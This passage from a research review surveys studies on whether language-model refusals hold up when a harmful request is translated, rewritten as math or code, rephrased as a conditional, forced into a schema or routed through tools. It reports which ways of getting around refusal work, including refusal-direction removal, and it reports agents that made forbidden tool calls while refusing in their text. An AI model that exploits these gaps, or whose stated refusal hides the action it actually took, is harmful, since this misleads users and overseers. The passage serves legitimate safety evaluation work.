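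Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests before and after she removed the refusal direction computed from each language.

| Language of the requests | Unaltered | English direction removed | Belarusian direction removed | Bashkir direction removed | Tajik direction removed |
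|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | 93.2% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 43.9% | 71.9% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 89.5% | 72.2% | 88.6% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 84.6% | 92.0% |

In Bashkir and Tajik, the model complied so often to begin with that the rate had little room to rise. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining room each change used up:

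effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

For the English direction and Bashkir requests, this ratio is (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879), or about 0.81. For the Bashkir direction and English requests, it is 0.01. Transfer is therefore asymmetric and depends on how well the model is aligned in the source language. The direction from Belarusian, a language in which the unaltered model still refused most harmful requests, worked well in every language except Bashkir.

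Ivanova concludes that directions from strongly misaligned languages do not reliably change refusals in any language. Her figures support a weaker claim for Tajik, whose direction had an effect of 0.63 on Belarusian requests and 0.30 on English ones. The model refused only 8 percent of harmful requests in Tajik, which left few refusals from which to compute a direction, so the result may partly reflect noise. The formula exaggerates small changes when compliance starts near 100 percent, and she tested only one model. She checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir.

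A direction's similarity to the English one does not reliably predict its effect on refusal in English. At the layer Ivanova used, the Bashkir and Tajik directions were almost at right angles to the English one, but removing the Tajik direction still raised compliance in English from 4.9 to 33.2 percent. The Bashkir direction resembled the English one most in later layers, and the Tajik direction in earlier ones, so a comparison at a single layer can miss a relationship. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares literal and culturally adapted requests using only activations, not the models' answers, so the same caution applies to its results.

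Ivanova also added the English refusal direction to see whether it could produce the missing refusals. Compliance fell to 1 percent in Belarusian, but only to 41 percent in Bashkir and 43 percent in Tajik, the languages in which the model was least safe.

### Whether the model recognizes the harm

Aziz and colleagues argue that models usually detect harm in low-resource languages but fail to act on it. They computed a harmfulness direction from high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. The scores ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer reached the level at which the model refuses.

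If the level is the problem, resetting it should help. The researchers used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language to set a new threshold. They then strengthened the harm signal for requests above the threshold and removed it for those below. The average harm gap in the six languages rose from 0.34 to 0.55. However, about two-thirds of the harmful requests that Qwen still answered had been correctly flagged and given the stronger signal.

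*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) challenges the evidence that models recognize the harm. The harmless requests in Aziz's study came from a general collection of instructions, so they differed from the harmful ones in wording and topic as well as harm. The new study replaced them with safe questions from XSTest that look alarming. For Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered AUC by only 0.003 in English and 0.017 in other high-resource languages, but by 0.276 in low-resource ones. Much of the earlier success in low-resource languages may therefore have come from differences in wording and topic.

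*Minionese* used harmless requests that closely matched the harmful ones, and its results suggest that both explanations are partly right. In the first three tiers, probes could tell harmful from harmless requests, even in languages where the models often failed to refuse. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes did little better than chance in the later layers. Resetting a threshold could help in the first three tiers, but for Yoruba and Zulu there is too little signal, and the model must first learn to understand harm in those languages. Aziz's repair also needs a test with harmless requests that look harmful, since a lower threshold could block many of them.

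## Code and formal mathematics

Pretraining includes large amounts of code and mathematics, so models can usually read both. If a harm judgment changes when a request is translated into either form, poor comprehension is a less likely cause than it would be with a cipher or Yoruba. Much depends on whether the translation only adds notation to the request or rebuilds it as a formal problem.

### Notation and reformulation

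Suppose three colleagues want to meet on Tuesday.

| Version | The request |
|---|---|
| Plain English | Find a start time, on the hour, for a one-hour meeting on Tuesday. Ana is free from 9 to 12, Ben is free from 11 to 15, and Chloe has to leave at 13. |
| Notation added | Find a start time t, on the hour, for a 1 h meeting ∈ Tuesday. Ana is free 9 → 12 ∧ Ben is free 11 → 15 ∧ Chloe has to leave at 13. |
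| Constraint problem | Find a whole number t such that 9 ≤ t ≤ 11, 11 ≤ t ≤ 14 and t ≤ 12. |

All three have the same answer, 11 o'clock. The version with added notation is still an English sentence that makes complete sense without the symbols. To write the constraint problem, someone had to work out what the sentence implies, for example that a one-hour meeting ending by 12 must start by 11. The constraint problem leaves out the people, the meeting and the day, so the same inequalities could describe a delivery or a dentist's appointment. A system can judge what such a problem is for only if the request or the conversation also shows what t stands for.

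In *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) found that harm judgments fail on requests put into mathematical form mostly because of how deeply the requests are reformulated, rather than because of the mathematical notation. However, the reformulated requests also differed in length and complexity.

This is evidence against the idea that unfamiliar characters cause the failure. If strange symbols were enough to prevent a refusal, adding them to a sentence should work about as well as restructuring it. The tests with look-alike letters showed that characters can still matter in other forms. This is probably because look-alike letters break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, while added notation leaves the words intact.

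In a formal problem, the unfamiliar part is more likely to be the combination of harmful content and a request for a solution. If safety training includes few such problems, mismatched generalization would explain the failure. Competing objectives may also contribute, since a well-posed problem prompts the model to solve it. Either way, a filter that removes unusual characters would turn the second version of the meeting request back into near-plain English but would not help with the third.

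### Code that models refuse more often than prose

Code does not always make a model less cautious. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RedCode*, tested agents, which are models that can run commands on a computer. They wrote 750 risky operations in Python, covering 25 kinds of risk, and used GPT-4 to turn them into short summaries and step-by-step descriptions in English. The agents worked inside an isolated container, and a script then checked what had happened, for example whether a file was gone. An agent based on GPT-3.5 gave these results:

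| Form of the request | Refused | Carried out | Tried and failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 19.1% | 79.3% | 1.6% |
| Short summary | 10.0% | 69.1% | 20.9% |
| Step-by-step description | 5.3% | 88.4% | 6.3% |

The agent refused code more often than either kind of prose. Guo and colleagues suggest that prose seems less risky because the agent must interpret it before anything runs. But the effect on the computer is the same, so the judgment should be too. Refusals alone are also a poor measure. The agent refused the summaries about half as often as code, but it completed fewer of the operations because its own programs often failed.

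Another test in the study suggests that some refusals depended on alarming words. A different agent refused 23 percent of requests to fetch a risky web page when the address contained words such as "dangerous", but only 0.8 percent of requests for the same page when random characters replaced those words.

The pattern seems to reverse in the part of *RedCode* that asks for malicious software, where the requests were partly written programs for the model to complete. GPT-4 refused 13.8 percent of them and GPT-4o 19.4 percent, while Claude Opus refused 98.9 percent. The researchers note that most of the models they tested had rejected plain-English requests for malware in earlier benchmarks, and they suspect that safety training covers code less well. The comparison with those benchmarks is loose because they used different requests.

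Both parts of the study used models from 2024 or earlier. Neither part included matched harmless requests, so the higher refusal rate for Python could reflect a general tendency to refuse to run supplied code. Some of the "risky" operations were only poor programming, such as omitting a default case, and an agent might reasonably run them.

### Requests for working code

Young and Moody (2026) argue in *Code as a Weapon* that coding models should meet a higher standard of refusal than general chat models, because a program may run exactly as written. Judging requests for working code more strictly is consistent with invariance, as the photo-sorting example showed.

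Young and Moody collected 6,675 prompts from eight public test sets and had five language models sort them into requests for working code and requests for knowledge. A majority of the models labeled 4,748 prompts as code and 1,923 as knowledge. An earlier panel of entirely different models had given the same label to 94.5 percent of the 3,133 prompts that both panels sorted, so the distinction seems clear enough to use. In four of the eight sets, more than 99 percent of the prompts asked for code, while others were mixed. Refusal rates from different sets can therefore measure quite different things.

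The same researchers reviewed thirteen such test sets in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) and concluded that the refusal rates measured on them are not comparable. The review also cites an unpublished study of theirs, in which thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations but fewer of the matched requests for working code. The difference ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models.

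That difference is in the wrong direction, although it is not a failure of invariance. A model that will not explain how a harmful program works should be at least as reluctant to write one. Until the study is published, outsiders cannot check how closely the requests matched or how many of the refused explanations were harmless.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem limits any filter that judges programs by their behavior. To apply it, Glukhov and colleagues work with Turing machines, idealized computers with unlimited memory. Let ⟨M⟩ be a text describing a machine M, and let L(M) be the set of inputs that M accepts, which serves as a definition of its behavior. A company chooses a set ℙ of permitted behaviors. The filter must then decide whether a text belongs to this set:

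P_TM = {⟨M⟩ : L(M) ∈ ℙ}

According to the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every machine whether its behavior is in ℙ, unless ℙ includes every behavior a machine can have or none of them. Checking whether a text describes a machine is easy, so a filter that could sort all texts into permitted and forbidden could also sort the descriptions of machines, which the theorem rules out.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever prints the word "lunch". Suppose one could. Take any program Q, and write a new program that runs Q with its output hidden and then prints "lunch". The new program prints the word exactly when Q finishes, so we could use the checker to tell whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

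The exception for real computers, which have limited memory, is little help in practice. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If a program running on it without outside input has not stopped after that many steps, it has repeated a state and will run forever. A checker could in principle wait that long, but even 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, allow roughly 10³⁰¹ states.

The theorem also does not rule out correct judgments about particular programs. A programmer can read a ten-line script and see that it sorts photos by date. A filter can block every program it cannot verify, but it will then refuse many harmless ones. It can also run a program in an isolated container, as Guo's group did, though one run shows only what the program does with one set of inputs.

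Predicting what a program does is only part of judging its harm. A program that deletes every file in a folder does the same thing whether the folder belongs to the user or to someone else, but the harm may differ. The theorem also doesn't justify treating a request in code differently from one in English. If both requests would produce the same program, its behavior is equally hard to predict in either case.

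### Harmless functions that combine into a harmful program

A filter that judged every program correctly could still miss harm spread over several requests. For example, a user might ask for a function that reads email addresses from a file, another that fills in a message template, and a third that sends messages on a schedule. Together, the three functions could be used to send birthday invitations or spam.

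Glukhov and colleagues argue that this problem affects any filter that judges outputs one at a time, because a user can request the parts in separate conversations. The user must know how to assemble them, or learn how from the model, so the parts are less dangerous than the finished program. The researchers recommend treating misuse as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users.

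A system has to consider several requests together to detect a harmful program requested in pieces. Judging each request the same way in every form does not solve this problem. A function for reading addresses can be part of a spam program, but it is not a translation of the whole program, and the judgment that it is harmless may be correct in every form.

### Sound mathematics in offensive wording

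A harmful request can look innocent when rewritten as mathematics, and a harmless calculation can be worded offensively. For example, a word problem might involve counting the insults when an uncle insults each of four cousins three times. The answer, 12, helps nobody do anything wrong. A filter that reacts to words may block this problem but miss the harmful request written as mathematics.

In *SafeMath*, Basu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) built ToxicGSM, a set of about 1,920 math word problems with harmful content. They took two- and three-step school-level problems from GSM8K and used a language model without safety training to add content from nine categories of harm, including fraud and harassment, while keeping the numbers and structure. A mathematical model then had to solve each problem, and people checked that those it solved were well-posed.

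The aim was a correct solution that did not repeat the offensive content. The researchers steered models toward it by altering their activations. They paired harmful questions with safe and unsafe answers, and computed a safety vector s from the differences in activations. A mathematics vector m came from correct and incorrect solutions in the same way. As a model solved a problem, they changed its activations h at every layer and token:

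h′ = h + αm + βs

Here α and β set the strength of each vector. The researchers then rescaled h′ to the original length of h to limit side effects. The table shows the percentage of ToxicGSM problems each model solved correctly.

| Model | Unaltered | Told to answer safely | Safety vector | Both vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaMath (8B) | 84.9% | 86.4% | 88.0% | 89.8% |
| LlamaMath (70B) | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.3% |
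| DeepSeekMath (7B) | 86.9% | 87.8% | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2Math (7B) | 78.2% | 70.9% | 78.8% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 77.7% | 49.0% | 77.7% | 79.6% |

The vectors did not reduce any model's accuracy, but an instruction to answer safely sharply reduced Qwen3's. Basu and colleagues conclude that safety steering improves mathematical reasoning in general, but the evidence is uneven. With the safety vector alone, Qwen3's accuracy rose by the equivalent of one problem. The researchers also chose the steering strength with the best trade-off for each model from a range, which can make small gains look more reliable than they are.

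Steering improved safety to a limited extent. Six students rated LlamaMath's answers to 200 problems and found 40.5 percent safe without steering and 50 percent safe with both steering vectors. Two other models improved by 7 to 7.5 percentage points.

ToxicGSM does not test whether a model recognizes a harmful request in mathematical form, because the calculations in its problems are always harmless. A model could answer every problem cleanly and correctly and still comply with a harmful request stated as a neutral-looking problem, so developers need to test both abilities.

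### Tests that pair prose with code

Few studies put the same request in prose and in code and also measure over-refusal. Banerjee and Mukherjee (2026), in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise, and Safe*, describe a lack of dedicated benchmarks for models that refuse a request in plain text but fulfill it in pseudocode, an outline of a program that a computer cannot run directly. They had helped build one for *How (un)ethical are instruction-centric responses of LLMs?* (2024), which introduced about 7,745 sensitive questions that a model can answer in either form. Asking for pseudocode increased unethical answers by about 2 to 38 percent in older models such as Llama 2. All the questions were sensitive or unethical, so the test could not measure refusals of harmless ones.

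Defense studies provide some of the missing evidence. *PurpCode* (2025) includes 589 harmless coding requests without harmful counterparts. *SkillShield* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added written security rules to the system prompts of six models and tested them on *RedCode*, which supplies each operation in several forms. Its main results combine the forms, so they do not show whether the rules work equally well in each. With the standard rules, the models refused an average of only 0.14 percent of 731 ordinary programming tasks, but those tasks were not matched to the harmful ones.

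A proper test should vary the form of the question and the form of the answer separately. A harmless task shows the four combinations.

| | Answer in prose | Answer as a program |
|---|---|---|
| **Question in prose** | Explain how to sort photos by date. | Write a program that sorts photos by date. |
| **Question in code** | An unfinished sorting function, with a request to explain the missing steps | The same function, with a request to complete it |

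The harm judgment should stay the same within each column, but within a row it may be stricter for the program. Each harmful request needs a harmless counterpart in all four cells. The test should also include versions that only add notation and are about as long as the reformulated ones, to separate the effect of reformulation from that of length.

Testers should also run the resulting programs in isolation, because a lower refusal rate doesn't always mean that a model completes more harmful operations. In tests by Wu and colleagues, one set of security rules cut the share of harmful operations that GPT-oss-120B completed from 67.3 to 7.4 percent, even though its refusal rate also fell, from 9.2 to 0.1 percent.

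## Fixed formats and tool calls

A request can change form and still be fully readable. A user can ask a question instead of giving a command, a developer can require the answer in a fixed format, and a model can act through a tool instead of writing a reply. The model doesn't have to decode anything in these cases, so if its refusals change with the form, misreading is an unlikely cause.

### Commands, questions and conditionals

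*Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether refusal depends on the type of sentence. The researchers took the harmful and harmless requests in *JailbreakBench*, all worded as commands, and had a language model rewrite each one in seven other ways. They sent each harmful request ten times to each of 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and counted a failure if any of the ten answers was harmful.

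Every model failed most often on conditional requests, which ask how someone would do something if they wanted to. The failure rate was between 15 points (Tülu 3, 70B) and 71 points (Apertus, 8B) higher than on commands. In three model families, this gap was wider for the larger model.

For the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, the researchers also counted refusals of harmless requests in each sentence type, using a single attempt per request.

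| Sentence type | Harmless example | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Explain how to boil an egg. | 100% | 25% | 0.75 |
| Statement | I want you to explain how to boil an egg. | 98% | 30% | 0.68 |
| Passive question | How is an egg boiled? | 90% | 8% | 0.82 |
| Present question | How do I boil an egg? | 89% | 16% | 0.73 |
| Future question | How will I boil an egg? | 88% | 16% | 0.72 |
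| Past question | How did people boil eggs? | 83% | 17% | 0.66 |
| Noun phrase | An explanation of the boiling of eggs | 79% | 13% | 0.66 |
| Conditional | If I wanted to boil an egg, how would I do it? | 76% | 8% | 0.68 |

Gemma refused commands and statements most often, whether the requests were harmful or harmless. Conditionals lowered both refusal rates, so the gap between them changed much less than the refusal rate for harmful requests did. With 100 requests of each kind, most of the differences in the gap could be due to chance. Sentence type seems to affect how readily Gemma refuses more than how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

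To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features, many with a recognizable meaning. One feature in an early layer responds to commands. Gemma had answered some harmful requests that were not phrased as commands, but it refused all of them when the researchers amplified this feature. Amplifying random features made it refuse an average of only 18 percent of them.

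The command feature carries no information about harm, yet amplifying it also made Gemma refuse harmless requests on sensitive topics that it had answered before. It refused 49 to 66 percent of them, depending on the sentence type. Three larger models almost never refused everyday commands, so command wording alone is not enough to cause a refusal. Klerings and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on a combination of apparent harm and sentence type.

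Training data is a likely source of the problem. In the public post-training collections for three model families, 59 to 87 percent of the prompts the researchers classified ended in a command instead of a question. When they trained a Llama-3.1-8B base model with safety examples worded only as commands, it failed on 85 percent of conditional requests. When the examples used varied sentence types, it failed on 8 percent of those requests, but its failures on commands rose from 0 to 23 percent.

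They also tested a Gemma-2-9B model retrained with Qi and colleagues' method, which extends the effect of safety training beyond the first few tokens of an answer. The difference between commands and the worst sentence type shrank only from 25 to 19 points, so safety training that reaches deeper into the answer does not necessarily cover more forms of the request.

### When a format leaves no room for refusal

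Software often needs a model's answer in a fixed structure, such as JSON. A developer can ask for the structure in the prompt, or enforce it with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break a schema. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer this kind of enforcement, according to *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents.

Suppose a cooking app accepts only a whole number of minutes. At each step, constrained decoding changes the model's probabilities as follows:

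p′(token) = p(token) / Z if the schema allows the token, and 0 if it does not

Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. If a model gives 95 percent probability to opening with "I'm sorry" and 5 percent to digits, the schema removes the apology and rescales the digits from 5 to 100 percent. The app receives a number, however likely a refusal was. A schema can avoid this by including a value that means "declined".

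*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that enforcing a format cannot lower the probability of a correct answer if the prompt and reasoning stay the same and the schema allows that answer. The proof is about accuracy, but the condition about the schema applies to safety too. If the right response is a refusal and the schema excludes refusals, the model cannot give the right response.

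*When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that multiple-choice questions with no option to refuse raised harmful-response rates, and that adding that option largely restored refusals in several of the more capable models. A model can still ignore a format that a prompt only requests, but it can't ignore one that is enforced. The most direct test of enforcement would compare harmful-response rates for the same schema with and without a "declined" value.

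Researchers know more about how formats affect accuracy, though they disagree about the cause. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that asking for a format lowered the accuracy of six open models by an average of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for enforcing it. Three recent commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format without enforcement. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Enforcing JSON lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 25.3 points, while asking for it changed the accuracy of three models by no more than 5.7 points in either direction. Neither result settles the safety question, because the schema allows the correct answers to exam questions, and a model could therefore keep its full accuracy even if the schema gave it no way to refuse.

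### Refusing in words after making the call

A tool call is a structured message that names a function and supplies its inputs, such as the title and time of a calendar entry. Other software then carries it out, so a model should be at least as cautious about making a call as about writing an answer. Several studies from 2026 found that models are less cautious about making calls.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, February 2026) tested six models as agents with simulated tools in six fields, including medicine, finance and law. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5. Of the 17,420 runs, 3,887 used legitimate requests as a control. Every model sometimes made a forbidden tool call while refusing the request in its final text. This still happened in 219 runs where the system prompt told the model to check that an action was authorized,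 or about 5 percent of the forbidden requests run with that prompt.

When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs but still made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79 percent). Claude made a forbidden call in 7 percent of the runs in which it refused in text.

Some of these cases may be less contradictory than they look. The researchers scored the last message, which the model wrote after its tool calls, so a model could have made the forbidden call, fetched private data, and only then decided not to share it.

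Claude's advantage also came largely from making fewer tool calls. With a neutral system prompt, it avoided forbidden calls in 80 percent of runs, compared with 21 to 33 percent for the other models, but it made no calls in 74 percent of runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 percent of the time.

### How the description of a tool affects refusal

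An agent's prompt describes the available tools, usually in a JSON schema. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang et al., July 2026) compared these schemas with "flattened" descriptions, which give the same functions and inputs in plain text without the nested fields and type labels. The study used 400 harmful requests and a minimally edited harmless version of each. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58 percent of the harmful requests in ordinary chat, but only 3 percent when the prompt set it up as an agent.

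The researchers computed a refusal direction from chat requests and measured how well it separated harmful from harmless requests in other settings. The table gives AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat with harmless text added to match the agent prompt's length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
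| Agent with tool schemas | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Agent with flattened descriptions | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Agent with schemas filled with invented words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Flattening the descriptions restored much of the separation, while replacing their content with invented words made little difference. The schema's format therefore matters more than what the tools do. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate schemas with taking action.

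A causal test in Llama subtracted the average change in activations that the schema format produced for harmful requests. Refusals rose from 5 to 47.5 percent, and harmful calls fell from 95 to 45 percent. Subtracting twice as much made 77.5 percent of the outputs unusable, so the method is better suited to experiments than to use as a safeguard.

As a practical safeguard, the researchers had the model first judge each request using flattened descriptions, and gave it the schemas only if it judged the request safe. They tested this on four models with 176 harmful tasks and 176 matched harmless ones from AgentHarm, a public test set for agents. The average refusal rate for harmful tasks rose from 23.8 to 70.6 percent. When the extra step used the original schemas instead, the rate was 45.0 percent.

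The accuracy figures imply that the safeguard also lowered the share of harmless tasks the models handled correctly, from about 98 percent to about 89 percent. One model, GPT-5.4-mini, refused fewer harmful tasks when judging with flattened descriptions (57.4 percent) than with schemas (66.4 percent), but it also made far fewer mistakes on harmless tasks.

### The presence of tools and the instruction to use them

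An agent's prompt usually both describes tools and tells the model to use them. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, September 2026) separated the effects of the two by sending the harmful AgentHarm requests to eight open models under several conditions. In one, the prompt listed the tools but told the model to answer in prose. The table gives refusal rates.

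| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools listed, told to answer in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
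| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Agent instructions alone had no consistent effect on refusals. Listing the tools lowered refusals in every model and accounted for 23 to 62 percent of the total decline from chat to tool use. Both Qwen models refused about 97 percent of requests in chat, but their refusal rates differed by 24 percentage points when they were told to use the tools.

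A change in scoring between conditions could explain part of the decline. A language model judged the replies in the two conditions without tools, but when tools were listed, the researchers checked whether the tested model had called the harmful one. A drop in the prose condition therefore means that models made harmful calls despite being told to answer in prose.

### Whether a refusal in text predicts a safe call

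*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, October 2026) measures how often a model that refuses a request in chat makes an unsafe call for the matching request with tools. Its 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and include 384 harmful requests that each appear once in chat and twice with tools. The table covers the version with tools and no added pressure. The table's last column comes from an experiment in which the researchers restored the refusal direction's activation to its level in chat.

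| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | Weaker refusal signal with tools? | Unsafe calls that stopped when the signal was restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | Yes | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | Yes | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | No | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | Yes | 90% |
| Command R7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | Yes | 34% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to follow a chat refusal with an unsafe call. Command R7B did this least often, but it called a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The versions with tools also named specific tools, so both the wording and the setting differed.

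Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (*Before Retrieval Begins*, October 2026) looked at refusals and tool calls within the same turn, which avoids the timing problem in the February study. They gave seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters a tool for fetching a web page, and paired 296 harmful requests with relevant pages. When a model called the tool for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn 33.6 percent of the time. The rate ranged from zero for Mistral-7B to 46.6 percent for Mistral-Nemo-12B.

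Fetching a page is less serious than sending money or deleting a file, and it can be a reasonable step before judging a request. But on average, 74.5 percent of the models' answers after fetching a page were harmful. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8 percent of harmful requests, but gave harmful answers to another 59.5 percent without fetching it.

### One weakened signal or separate pathways

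The difference between text and tool calls might arise because a tool schema weakens the signal that normally leads to refusal, or because refusal in each depends on partly separate pathways in the model.

Pan's, Rodríguez's and Gupta's groups all measured nearly the same signal, the difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests. Rodríguez's group called it a harm direction, and the others called it a refusal direction. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC of the chat direction fell from 0.927 to 0.740 in Pan's tests when the prompt included tools, and from 0.947 to 0.809 in Rodríguez's. The signal was weaker but still readable in both sets of tests, though Pan's group emphasizes the loss and Rodríguez's group emphasizes the information that remains.

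A weaker signal does seem to matter, since in all five of Gupta's models unsafe calls were more likely when the signal was low. But in four of them, restoring it stopped only a minority of unsafe calls, mostly because the model then made no call at all. The refusal direction itself may be part of the problem, because removing it in chat made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often, when it should have made them refuse less.

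A weaker harm signal does not fully explain why models refuse less often with tools than in chat. Rodríguez and colleagues found that, at the same signal strength, models still refused far less often with tools, especially for the requests that registered as least harmful. They also identified the neurons that contributed most to the signal in each setting. In seven of the eight models, each setting's signal weakened more when they switched off its own neurons than when they switched off the other setting's. A similar test on attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, gave no consistent result, so the pathways for the two settings are probably only partly separate.

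The balance between a shared signal and separate pathways differs by model. In Rodríguez's and Gupta's studies, Llama-3.1-70B's chat and tool directions had low cosine similarities, 0.26 and 0.21 respectively. Its signal did not weaken measurably with tools in Gupta's tests, which favors separate pathways. The Qwen3 models had similarities of 0.54 to 0.74, which fits a shared signal better. Gemma 3 scored 0.80 in one study and the Gemma 4 models no more than 0.25 in the other, so the answer may change even between generations of the same model.

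If the two decisions share a signal, training a model to refuse in text should also reduce harmful calls. Nawal and colleagues tested this by training seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary exchanges, none involving tools. The rate of harmful calls fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B, and these models still made at least 94.9 percent of harmless calls. In the other four models, the training reduced or disrupted ordinary tool use, so their results do not show whether caution transferred. The researchers trained each model only once. They recommend comparing training on text refusals with training on the decision to call a tool.

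## Training models to treat different forms alike

The simplest way to make a model refuse harmful requests in a new form is to train it on examples of refusals in that form. This worked well for Li and colleagues' cipher, and developers can do the same for languages, sentence types and output formats. It is harder to make the model cautious with forms that developers did not think to include.

### Adding refusals language by language

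Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, built a set of refusals in 12 European languages. They started from two versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusal direction other developers had removed, so that any refusals would mostly come from the new training. Each training example paired a harmful prompt with a refusal and a harmful answer. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to make the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer. The table gives harmful-response rates on 1,400 new prompts per language.

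| Languages in the training data | 8B model, average | 70B model, average | 70B model, worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 59.4% | 67.9% | 88.9% (Polish) |
| English only | 2.5% | 5.1% | 19.8% (Slovenian) |
| Six high-resource languages | 3.2% | 2.9% | 11.1% (Slovenian) |
| All except English | 2.1% | 2.0% | 8.3% (Polish) |
| All twelve | 3.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% (Slovenian) |

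For the larger model, training on English examples alone left a clear gap in Slovenian, and training on examples in all 12 languages nearly closed it. The 12-language set was 12 times as large as the English one, so the amount of data may explain part of the improvement. For the smaller model, English alone did slightly better than all 12 languages, although the paper concludes that the balanced 12-language set was best for both models.

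English-only training also reduced the share of the smaller model's answers written in the user's language, by nearly 40 percent in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English counts as safe, but a Czech speaker may be unable to read it.

The researchers also trained the smaller model on one language at a time. After training in English, it gave harmful answers to 6.2 percent of prompts in Latvian. After training in Latvian, it gave harmful answers to 35.0 percent of prompts in English. After training in Spanish, the rate was 1.9 percent in Portuguese and 23.8 percent in Latvian. Safety training therefore carries over better from some languages than from others, and better between closely related languages.

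Earlier safety training may also have helped these models. Llama 3.1 had gone through it before anyone removed its refusal direction, so a few thousand English examples may have restored an old mechanism instead of building a new one.

### Why a list of forms is not invariance

A model trained on refusals in English, Polish and one cipher can learn a separate habit for each. The examples don't show that a fourth form is another way of asking for the same thing. Long's group found this limit with word games. Adding forms can also shift errors from some forms to others. In Klerings's experiment, training on varied sentence types led to more failures on commands.

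Fixed training examples also go out of date. If a company changes its rules on medical advice, for instance, someone has to rewrite the sample answers in every form. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) calls this "specification staleness" and proposes using the model's own responses as training targets. If the model already responds well to the plain request, it can be trained to give that response to every altered version.

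### How consistency training works

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it responds to the original. Take this pair:

- **Original, x:** How long should I boil an egg so the yolk stays soft?
- **Altered, T(x):** I'm sure it takes 20 minutes, but how long should I boil an egg so the yolk stays soft?

In the version that trains on output, the model first answers x, perhaps with "About six minutes." The developers check that such answers are good and then train the model to give the same answer, y, to T(x). They minimize this loss:

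L_output = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | T(x), y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

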